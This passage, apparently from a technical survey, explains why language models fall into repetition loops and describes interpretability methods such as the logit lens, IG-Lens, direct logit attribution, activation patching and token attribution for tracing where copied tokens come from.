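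Li and colleagues later tested whether high inflow explained the improvement. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered rep-2 from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that also occurred repeatedly within a sentence lowered it to 43.62%, although this affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised it to 52.41%. Most of the benefit apparently came from removing repeats.

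*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Markov chain can represent a transformer exactly if each state is a whole context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of just ten tokens, the chain has about 10⁴⁷ states. If the context keeps growing, the chain never returns to an earlier state, so returning to a word no longer explains a loop.

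Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, instead followed loops in GPT-2 and Pythia from one repetition to the next and measured the lead, in logits, of the loop's next token over its closest competitor. The smallest lead in each repetition grew at first and then levelled off. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving the loop is roughly proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is that smallest lead. With a single competitor 5 logits behind, the model leaves at that step about once in 150 repetitions at T = 1 and once in 22,000 at T = 0.5. Because the lead levels off, sampling at any positive temperature would eventually end the loop, but the output often reaches its length limit first. If the lead kept growing steadily, some loops would never end.

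### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They sorted each of five datasets by rep-2, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and their output was generally more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. This correlation could have other causes, since highly repetitive articles probably also differ in subject and form.

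A more direct test, repetition dropout, keeps all the training text but randomly prevents the model from attending to repeated sequences while it learns. As a control, Li and colleagues blocked the same number of random tokens. These are the rep-2 scores:

| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random tokens blocked | Repeated tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Wikitext-103) | 3.56% | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% |
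| Legal texts (FreeLaw) | 2.77% | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 4.53% | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% |

The large difference between the last two columns shows that repeated tokens in particular matter. But the treatment also made the Wikipedia model worse at predicting human text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26, as one would expect if copying is useful. It also interferes with attention, which models use to copy, so it can't cleanly separate the influence of the data from that of the network.

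Results from larger and more recent models were consistent with the data explanation. Llama-2-7B had a rep-2 score of 47.79% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a score of 5.54%, lowered this to 15.08%. Fine-tuning instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, with a score of 10.31%, raised it to 54.10%. The two datasets differ in more than repetition, so the difference in results can't be attributed to repetition alone. Increasing model size didn't eliminate repetition either. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

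Şahin and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 1-billion-parameter models. Their method, HAPAX, stops training the model to predict the 31.7% of tokens that complete a two-token sequence seen earlier, without changing the text or the attention. After 5,000 training steps, they showed each model a string of random tokens, repeated the string up to its last token, and had the model predict that token. The ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control model that skipped training on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying wasn't due to less training.

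By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. But it could still learn from examples in the prompt when the answer wasn't there to copy, as with countries and their capitals. On 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples excluded the right answer, the HAPAX model scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. This suggests that models can learn some tasks from examples without being trained to copy, though both models were weak by current standards.

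Repetition in the data also affects whether a network develops induction heads, the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in toy transformers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer models with 50 million parameters on artificial text with controlled repetition. They varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. When recurrences made up 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. If the same token followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. This suggests that networks learn to copy when earlier text predicts later text well enough.

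### Simple patterns first

In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) propose instead that networks learn simple repetitive patterns before complicated ones, and that training usually stops too early to correct this. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on only 1,000 passages to watch it overfit. Early on, about 90% of its predictions were tokens that already occurred in the context. Its ability to predict unseen text peaked at around step 1,500, when it still predicted far too many repeats. More training reduced the repetition but made the text less coherent.

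The 90% figure is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. A model that always predicted "the" would also score close to 100%, because almost any long passage already contains "the". Early in training, models may favour common tokens without copying anything.

Guan and Huang also trained GPT-2 on three versions of Wikipedia and counted how often greedy decoding ended in a loop:

- Ordinary passages led to loops in 60.42% of outputs.
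- Passages of 30 unrelated sentences led to loops in 96.04%.
- Passages of unrelated sentences, chosen so that any five neighbours shared at most one token (usually the full stop), led to loops in 1.67%.

They take this as evidence that the models loop because they fail to learn non-repetitive patterns longer than a sentence. But the last two versions support the data explanation at least as well. Neither contains coherent passages, yet the one without repeated words almost never produces loops.

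Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, provide better evidence that early repetition doesn't depend on the data. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the next one, and this share fell as the model learned the task. In another task, the correct outputs never contained the same token twice in a row, but the model still used only a few different tokens early in training. The repetition largely disappeared when they started training with the attention weights from a finished model, so the bottleneck seems to be how slowly the model learns where to attend.

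Large models go through a similar phase. Early in training, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters answered many questions with a single repeated token, such as a line break. Their internal vectors at different positions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. In OLMo-2 7B, this similarity fell from 0.93 at training step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The phase is too short to explain loops in a finished model, unless it has some lasting effect.

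### Repetition when a model runs out of answers

The explanations so far barely address why a model loops on one prompt and not on another. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, propose that repetition is the simplest of several things a model falls back on when it lacks knowledge. They asked models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families for lists of 25 facts, often where far fewer exist, such as 25 colours of the Olympic rings. They classed each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item.

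Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while large ones invented more facts. Longer training also shifted models from repetition to invention, as did instruction tuning, with some exceptions. The prompts' demand for 25 items doesn't fully explain this shift. When Ivgi and colleagues dropped that demand, repeats still fell from an average of 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature also replaced repeats with inventions, and it produced fewer correct answers. Users may well be worse off with inventions, since an invented fact is harder to spot than a repeated one.

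The same order appeared within individual answers. Pythia-12B almost always began with correct facts, moved on to invented ones and ended with repeats. Ivgi and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty, but the experiment's design makes such an order likely. A model can't repeat an item until it has listed one, and once it has listed all five ring colours, it can only invent, repeat or stop. Every repeat also makes the next more probable. Uncertainty and self-reinforcement therefore both grow as the list gets longer, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

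More recent models offer examples for and against the idea. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* records a case in which Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 received an apparently corrupted string and no question. The model wrote that it should ask for clarification, then analysed the string for another 19,498 tokens, until it reached the limit. By contrast, the Qwen3.5 model that kept announcing its final answer had already settled on a clear reply, so not knowing what to say can't explain its loop.

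### Which explanations can be true together

Some of these accounts explain why models learn to copy, and others explain how loops start and continue. The Bayesian example gives a reason why training on text with repeats should produce a model that copies, and HAPAX supports the same explanation by confirming that removing the reward for copying removes most of the ability. Uncertainty may determine when a loop starts, because a model with no good continuation is more likely to copy one, and self-reinforcement then keeps the loop going.

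The high-inflow explanation competes more directly with the data explanation, but has less support. Repeating a random string makes a model more likely to repeat it again, even though its tokens don't usually follow one another in ordinary text, and merging high-inflow pairs at random didn't reduce repetition. High-inflow words might still make a first repeat more likely.

Li and colleagues go further, claiming that repetition in the data is the common factor behind rival explanations, including those that blame the training objective. Their results support this only in part. They retested ScaleGrad, a training method that discourages tokens already present in the context. It lowered rep-2 from 47.05% to 12.49% when applied to all such tokens, to 17.53% when applied only to repeated ones, and to 22.97% when applied to an equally large random selection. Targeting repeated tokens helped more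 than choosing at random, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that different mechanisms sustain repetition that follows natural text and repetition induced by examples in the prompt, so there may be more than one kind of loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models but reports that severe loops have returned in reasoning models. The training examples for reasoning models are full of backtracking and reflection, which may contribute to the loops, as may learning errors.

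Giving the list questions to a HAPAX model could separate the data explanation from the fallback explanation. If it invented facts where an ordinary model of the same size repeated itself, uncertainty alone would not be enough to produce repetition. If it still looped, the reward for copying could not be the only cause.

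## Methods for tracing where a token's probability comes from

Suppose a sentence in the prompt mentions honey, and the model later writes "honey". One can ask which parts of the network raised the word's probability and which earlier tokens did. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because an attention head may have raised the logit using information from any of several sentences, and a single sentence may have acted through dozens of heads and feed-forward layers.

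### Reading a prediction before the last layer

If h is the residual-stream vector at the current position partway through the network, the final logits are:

logits = norm(h + all later updates) · W

Here the updates are what the remaining layers add, norm is the rescaling step, and W holds the stored vectors for the vocabulary. The logit lens simply leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h) = norm(h) · W

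To use it, a researcher runs the model once, saves the vector after each layer, and applies this formula and then softmax to each vector. This gives a provisional probability for every token at every layer, with no extra training.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The provisional predictions usually approached the final one gradually. One test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later continued "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became the top prediction only in the last layers. In a passage that repeated itself exactly, the pattern likewise became visible only in the upper half of the network.

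The model may have found a word before the layer where the word first appears. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. At the position of the first "plasma", the word itself kept an unusually high rank through the layers, and nostalgebraist guessed that this is how the model keeps a rare word available for copying.

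The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. After "toast with", that token would be "with", which someone studying repetition could easily mistake for a copied word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the model's output probabilities by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

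One reason is that layers may represent the same information in different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's reading match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, without changing the model. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, this made the readings much less biased and lowered their perplexity. But a lens trained this way can use any information that predicts the final output, even information that the later layers don't use. They therefore removed from the model's vectors the directions that most affected the lens, and found that this tended to have a large effect on the model's output too.

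A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the later layers with their average effect over 1,000 prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that it recovers meaningful words from earlier layers than the logit lens can. The Jacobian lens counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one, so it shows which words the model is disposed to produce at some point. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lens's readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

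### How much each layer adds

Lens readings give a level at each layer, and one often wants the increments. Duc Anh Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides a token's probability among layers so that the shares add up exactly. Let f(h) be the token's probability when one applies the final rescaling, W and softmax to a vector h. Nguyen chooses some layers, ending with the last, and calls their vectors h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₖ. An average vector, h₀, serves as the starting point. The share of the j-th chosen layer is an integral along the straight line from the previous vector to its own:

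shareⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(hⱼ₋₁ + a(hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁)) · (hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁) da = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

The gradient ∇f measures how fast the probability changes as the vector moves, so integrating it along the line gives the total change between the two ends. When one adds up the shares, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is a telescoping sum, and only the ends remain:

share₁ + share₂ + … + shareₖ = f(hₖ) − f(h₀)

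Computing the integral from gradients at a limited number of points would introduce a small error. Nguyen's default method avoids this by dividing the line into steps and adding up the observed changes in f. The sum telescopes to f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁) for any number of steps.

By definition, f(hⱼ) is the logit lens's probability for the token at that layer. The default estimate of each share is therefore one logit-lens reading minus the previous one, except that the first share starts from the average vector. The shares add up exactly because they are successive differences, and they have the same bias as the lens.

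Nguyen's example asks Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, for the capital of Vietnam. The model answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", with "Hanoi" split into the tokens "H" and "anoi". The printed results omit the last layer, so the layer 16 column below is the remainder:

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
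| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The depth at which a word becomes readable doesn't show whether it was copied. "Capital" and "Vietnam", which occur in the question, emerged earlier than "Hanoi", which doesn't. But GPT-2's "plasma" was also a copy, and it emerged last.

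Nguyen also defines an onset layer, the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the token's probability has become readable. For "capital" this is layer 12, but the first share covers everything up to that layer, so the real onset may be earlier. Nguyen proposes testing whether onsets are meaningful by switching off or replacing layers and seeing whether the onset layer matters most to the token's probability. The paper does not report such a test. Its numerical checks confirm that the shares add up, which the algebra already guarantees.

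### Splitting a logit among components

The lenses treat a layer as a whole. Direct logit attribution goes further and splits a token's final logit among individual heads and feed-forward layers. It uses the same sum of contributions as Elhage and colleagues' work on toy transformers. Leaving the rescaling aside, the logit of token y is:

logit(y) = r · e + Σ r · (attention update) + Σ r · (feed-forward update)

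Here r is the stored vector for y, e is the current token's initial vector, and the sums run over all layers. To include the rescaling, one can compute its factor from the actual run and treat it as a constant, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does in a study of forbidden words. The contributions then add up to the real logit, but not to a probability, because softmax isn't linear.

One can split an attention update further, by head and by the earlier position each head reads from:

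contribution of one head from position j = αⱼ · (r · V · xⱼ)

αⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the rescaled vector the head reads there, and V is the matrix it applies to that vector. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums such contributions over whole stretches of the prompt, which links the components to the text. This link is imprecise because, after the first layer, xⱼ already contains information that heads have brought in from earlier tokens. A contribution attributed to the full stop after "honey" may therefore come from "honey" itself.

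Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for this calculation, since a head can attend strongly to a position and write nothing that raises the probability of y. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of transformers trained on a problem in number theory, found that the prime numbers that mattered most to the output weren't the ones that received the most attention.

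Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that this misses effects that pass through later layers. A later head may amplify or cancel a component's output, so a component with a positive direct contribution can lower the logit overall. A head may also write something unrelated to y that a later feed-forward layer converts into support for y. The method then attributes that support to the feed-forward layer and none of it to the head. This problem is most serious for early heads because they have more layers after them.

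### Changing a component and running the model again

To find out what the model would have done without a component, a researcher has to change the component's output and rerun the model. In ablation, the researcher replaces that output with zeros or with its average over many texts, recomputes the later layers, and compares the token's logit with its normal value. Unlike direct logit attribution, ablation includes effects that pass through later layers.

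The two methods work well in sequence. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used direct logit attribution to find that certain heads in a model trained on Sudoku lowered the logits of digits already present in a row, column or box. Replacing one such head's output with its average confirmed this. The suppression gap was 1.43 logits for those digits and −0.17 for a control.

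A small effect doesn't prove that the model made no use of the ablated part, because another component may do the same job. The rescaling step can also hide an effect, because removing a large output usually shortens the final vector and rescaling then magnifies whatever is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this alone could make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. A large effect can mislead too, because replacing an output with zeros may give later layers inputs they never receive in normal use.

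Activation patching avoids unnatural values by taking them from another run. The researcher prepares two prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't, and saves the internal values from the first. While the model processes the second prompt, the researcher replaces one component's output with the saved one. The usual score uses the lead Δ of one token over another in logits:

patching score = (Δ patched − Δ without) / (Δ with − Δ without)

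A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully reproduced the behaviour. Patching in this direction tests whether a component's output is enough to produce the behaviour, given the rest of the second run. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that output.

The choice of second prompt matters as much as the choice of component. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that some ways of corrupting a prompt put the model into abnormal states and give misleading results. For copying, a good pair of prompts differs in a single word, such as "honey" in one and "paint" in the other. If one prompt omits the whole sentence containing that word, the later tokens also shift position, and the score reflects both changes.

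### Which earlier tokens mattered

None of this requires looking inside the network if the question is about the text. The most direct approach is to remove something from the prompt and score the original response again:

influence = log P(response | full prompt) − log P(response | shortened prompt)

The researcher feeds in the existing response token by token, so the model doesn't generate anything new, and adds up the tokens' log probabilities. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a common variant that replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-text tokens.

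The effect of removing text from a prompt depends on what remains. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the response may become less likely for that reason alone. If the prompt contains a phrase twice, removing either copy may have little effect, although removing both would have a large one. This problem is more extreme in a loop with dozens of copies.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over everything the token could have been. Their score for the token at position i of the prompt is:

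Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σᵥ P(response | prompt with v at position i) · B(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. B(v) is the probability of finding v at that position, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so Shilpika and colleagues compute B(v) with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of v after the preceding words by the probability of the following words once v is in place, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

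A positive score means the actual token made the response more likely than replacements would on average, and a negative score means it made the response less likely. For one negative token, the second half of "Passage" in a prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to an ending that suggested "Sentence". Changing the word to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer.

The score also depends on how easily the token can be guessed from the rest of the prompt. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.5 with the actual token and 0.05 with its only plausible replacement. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 10% likely, the denominator is 0.095 and the score is 1.66. If it makes the token 90% likely, the denominator is 0.455 and the score is 0.09. The token has the same effect on the response in both cases. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the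 token was irrelevant or that the rest of the prompt already implied it.

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts, and their score usually roughly matched or beat five existing methods. However, the full calculation involves 6.4 million altered prompts for a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, so they suggest summing only over the most likely replacements.

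Integrated gradients are much cheaper. The method represents the prompt by its initial vectors x and gradually moves them from a neutral baseline x⁰, often all zeros, to their real values. Along the way it records how strongly the chosen score f responds to each input number:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + a(x − x⁰)) da

Adding up the values for one token's vector gives that token's attribution. In theory, the attributions of all tokens sum exactly to f(x) − f(x⁰), a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with a few dozen steps or more. The path between the baseline and the real prompt passes through vectors that represent no actual token, so the result depends partly on how the model responds to inputs it would never receive.

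### The Attribution Contract

Giang Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that because a model's own output is also part of its input, an attribution score means little until one specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- The *score* is the number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log probability.
- *Conditioning* is whatever the analyst holds fixed. It still affects the model but can't receive any of the attribution.
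- The *output* is the text to explain, for instance one token or a whole answer.
- The *process* is how the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, but diffusion models refine a whole passage in several rounds.
- The *eligible features* are the parts of the input, or of the process, that can receive attribution.

Nguyen's example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. The model answers "Le chien est noir", and one wants to explain "noir". If all earlier tokens are eligible, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely and determine its form. If the analyst holds them fixed and makes only the prompt eligible, it goes mainly to "black". Both results are correct. The table shows how these contracts differ from each other and from one for the whole answer, all for a model that writes from left to right:

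| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Output | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log probability of "noir" | nothing | "noir" | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | log probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | "noir" | prompt |
| Span-level prompt | log probability of the whole answer | "Le chien est noir" | "Le chien est noir" | prompt |

To measure the difference, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from a public dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own output received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template's markup the remaining 36%. Much of the template's share went to the marker at the start of the text, which tends to attract attention without carrying content.

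Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as an explanation in terms of the prompt. For example, suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution for it goes to the words the model wrote just before. This doesn't show that the source document played no part. To find out which passage of the document contributed to the error, one has to hold the preceding part of the summary fixed and allow only the document to receive attribution.

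Holding the output fixed also changed which parts of the prompt seemed important. On average, 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63. Measuring the token's probability or log probability instead of its logit had a similar effect, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Many studies of copying measure logits, but many users care about probabilities, so the studies and the users may get different answers about the same prompt.

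The 29% is specific to one method, one model and short answers. It is a share of absolute values, so tokens that made the output less likely count the same as tokens that made it more likely. In longer answers, the model's own words make up more of the context and may well receive a larger share.

The completeness property also failed in these tests. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and the choice of blocks changed abruptly as the inputs moved from baseline to real values. With 200 steps, the attributions missed the correct total by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen fixed the choice of blocks. The rankings were still informative. For 91% of the tokens under study, removing tokens in order of attribution lowered the output's score faster than removing them at random.

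### Influence through the model's own words

A method that holds the model's earlier output fixed misses any influence that passed through that output. For example, a model may copy a price from the question into its working and then calculate the answer from it. With the working held fixed, the price in the question may seem to have had hardly any influence on the answer.

Walker and Ewetz include such indirect paths by building a graph in which every token is a node. They apply an existing attribution method to each generated token, with the prompt and all earlier output eligible. They then set negative attributions to zero and scale the rest so that each generated token's incoming influences sum to 1. If the matrix A contains these direct influences, the total influences are:

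Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers paths through one intermediate token, and higher powers cover longer paths. The series ends because tokens can only influence later tokens.

Suppose that 80% of the influence on the first generated token comes from prompt word P and 20% from prompt word Q. The second token receives 10% of its influence from P, 30% from Q and 60% from the first token. Q has three times as much direct influence on the second token as P. But adding the influence that passes through the first token gives P a total of 10% + 60% × 80% = 58% and Q a total of 42%, so P has more influence overall.

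Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly at the level of sentences. In arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they checked whether each relevant sentence received a fair share of the attribution. For Llama 3 8B, adding indirect paths to the remove-and-rescore method raised the proportion of relevant sentences that did from 26% to 44%. The graphs did better in 17 of 20 comparisons across five attribution methods and four models. The graphs were also better at finding sentences whose removal made the original output less likely.

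Dropping negative influences is a serious limitation for the study of copying, because an instruction that makes a word less likely disappears from the graph. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative values and found that the totals became unstable. The scaling also makes the influences on each generated token sum to 1, and all of that influence ultimately goes back to the prompt, so the prompt gets full credit even for a word the model would have written after almost any prompt.

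### One copied word, step by step

The breakfast example from earlier shows how the methods fit together. The prompt now reads "The shop next door sells honey. For breakfast she had toast with", and greedy decoding picks "honey". All the numbers are invented. As before, the logits are 2 for "butter", 1.5 for "jam" and 3 for "honey", and other tokens have negligible probability.

The researcher first replaces "honey" in the prompt with "paint" and rescores the original output. The logit of "honey" falls from 3 to 0 and its probability from 62.9% to 7.8%. The drop shows that the word in the first sentence caused the increase in this prompt, but not necessarily through copying, since a mention of honey might also have made sweet foods in general more likely. When the researcher uses "beehives" instead, the logit is 0.5, so the topic probably accounts for a small part of the 3 logits and the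 word itself for most.

The next method, the logit lens, gives "honey" a probability of 4% after layer 16, 45% after layer 18, 71% after layer 22 and 62.9% at the end of the original run of this 24-layer model. IG-Lens would give the differences, which are +41 points from layer 16 to 18, +26 from 18 to 22 and −8 from 22 to 24. In the run with "paint", the reading never exceeds 8%. The word becomes readable in layers 17 and 18, which narrows the search. The readings don't show which component wrote it there, or whether earlier layers had already prepared it in a form the lens can't detect.

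Direct logit attribution then splits the final logit of "honey" in both runs:

| Component | Prompt with "honey" | Prompt with "paint" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 17 | 1.8 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Head B, layer 18 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Feed-forward layers 18–24 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

Head A makes the largest direct contribution, and 1.7 of its 1.8 logits come from the position of "honey" in the first sentence. But the table can't show whether the feed-forward layers added their 0.9 independently or in response to head A.

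The researcher ablates head A by replacing its output with the one it had in the run with "paint". The logit of "honey" falls from 3 to 0.9, its probability drops to 17%, and greedy decoding switches to "butter". The logit falls by 2.1, which is more than head A's direct contribution of 1.8. A new attribution shows that the feed-forward layers now add 0.7 less, so they had been amplifying head A, while head B adds 0.4 more and makes up for part of the loss.

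The model therefore depended on head A for about 70% of the boost in this prompt. The reverse replacement tests how much of the boost the head can produce on its own. Suppose the researcher puts the head's output from the "honey" run into the "paint" run, and the logit of "honey" rises from 0 to 1.9 while "butter" stays at 2. The lead of "honey" over "butter" then goes from −2 to −0.1. In the original run it was +1, so the patch recovers 1.9 of the 3-point difference between the runs, a patching score of 0.63.

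Head A might copy any word, or it might copy only food words. Repeating the experiment with words unrelated to food would distinguish the two. The researcher would also need to test prompts that require an exact quotation, because the head that copies "honey" by mistake in this prompt may be necessary for quoting correctly.

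## Experiments that switch off the parts responsible for copying

In the worked example, one invented attention head supplied most of the boost for "honey". Researchers have searched real models for such heads, and for smaller parts that promote copying. They usually test a part by switching it off and measuring how much copying remains.

### How an induction head continues a passage

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in toy transformers with two layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for them in larger ones. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, so one-layer transformers have none. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

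1. An early head adds information about the preceding token to every position. The vector at "sat" now also records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the final "cat", the induction head compares the current token with these records. It puts most of its attention on the position whose record matches, which is that of "sat".
3. The head then writes to the residual stream in a way that raises the logit of "sat".

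If the model picks "sat", the same steps promote "on", and so on through the passage. The match depends only on whether two tokens are the same, so the head works just as well on random strings. Olsson and colleagues use such strings to identify induction heads in larger models. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

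Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and in small models it shrank greatly when they switched those heads off. For large models, they had only correlational evidence. Their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning also requires the heads to match tokens that are similar but not identical.

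Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later ran ablations on larger models, including Llama-3-8B. Switching off 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced the models' ability to learn from examples, and performance fell more with examples in the prompt than without. In another test, they left the heads on but blocked the attention from a token to whatever had followed it earlier. Performance dropped by about as much, so the heads' contribution seems to come from the matching itself. Removing the heads to prevent unwanted copying would therefore also make the models worse at learning from examples.

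### Heads that lower the score of a copied word

Some attention heads suppress copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the context. Because of that prediction, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

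For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with deleting its whole output:

share explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression kept / D with the whole output deleted)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions on web text. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of the head's direct effect on the output, even on text that wasn't designed to elicit it. McDougall and colleagues don't know why models develop such heads. If larger models have them too, the probability increases in the prompt experiments are what remains after suppression, and the underlying tendency to copy is stronger than those increases indicate.

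### Searching for entrainment heads

Induction heads can't easily explain contextual entrainment, which occurs even when there is no earlier passage to match. Niu and colleagues therefore searched the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for others that could explain it.

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, so they used differentiable masking. Each head gets an adjustable score that determines how likely the search is to switch it off. The search repeatedly draws a set of heads, sets their outputs to zero and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent to reduce:

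loss = (logit of planted token − logit of right answer) + λ · (average probability of switching a head off)

The last term, whose weight is λ, keeps the set small. Niu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals, and tested the result on facts that the search hadn't used. The sets contained between 30 and 110 heads, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the total. These are the average logits for capital cities, where the search selected 36 heads:

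| | All heads on | 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Planted token, no context | 8.75 | 7.87 |
| Planted token, with context | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Right answer's lead, no context | 10.76 | 11.62 |
| Right answer's lead, with context | 7.69 | 13.20 |

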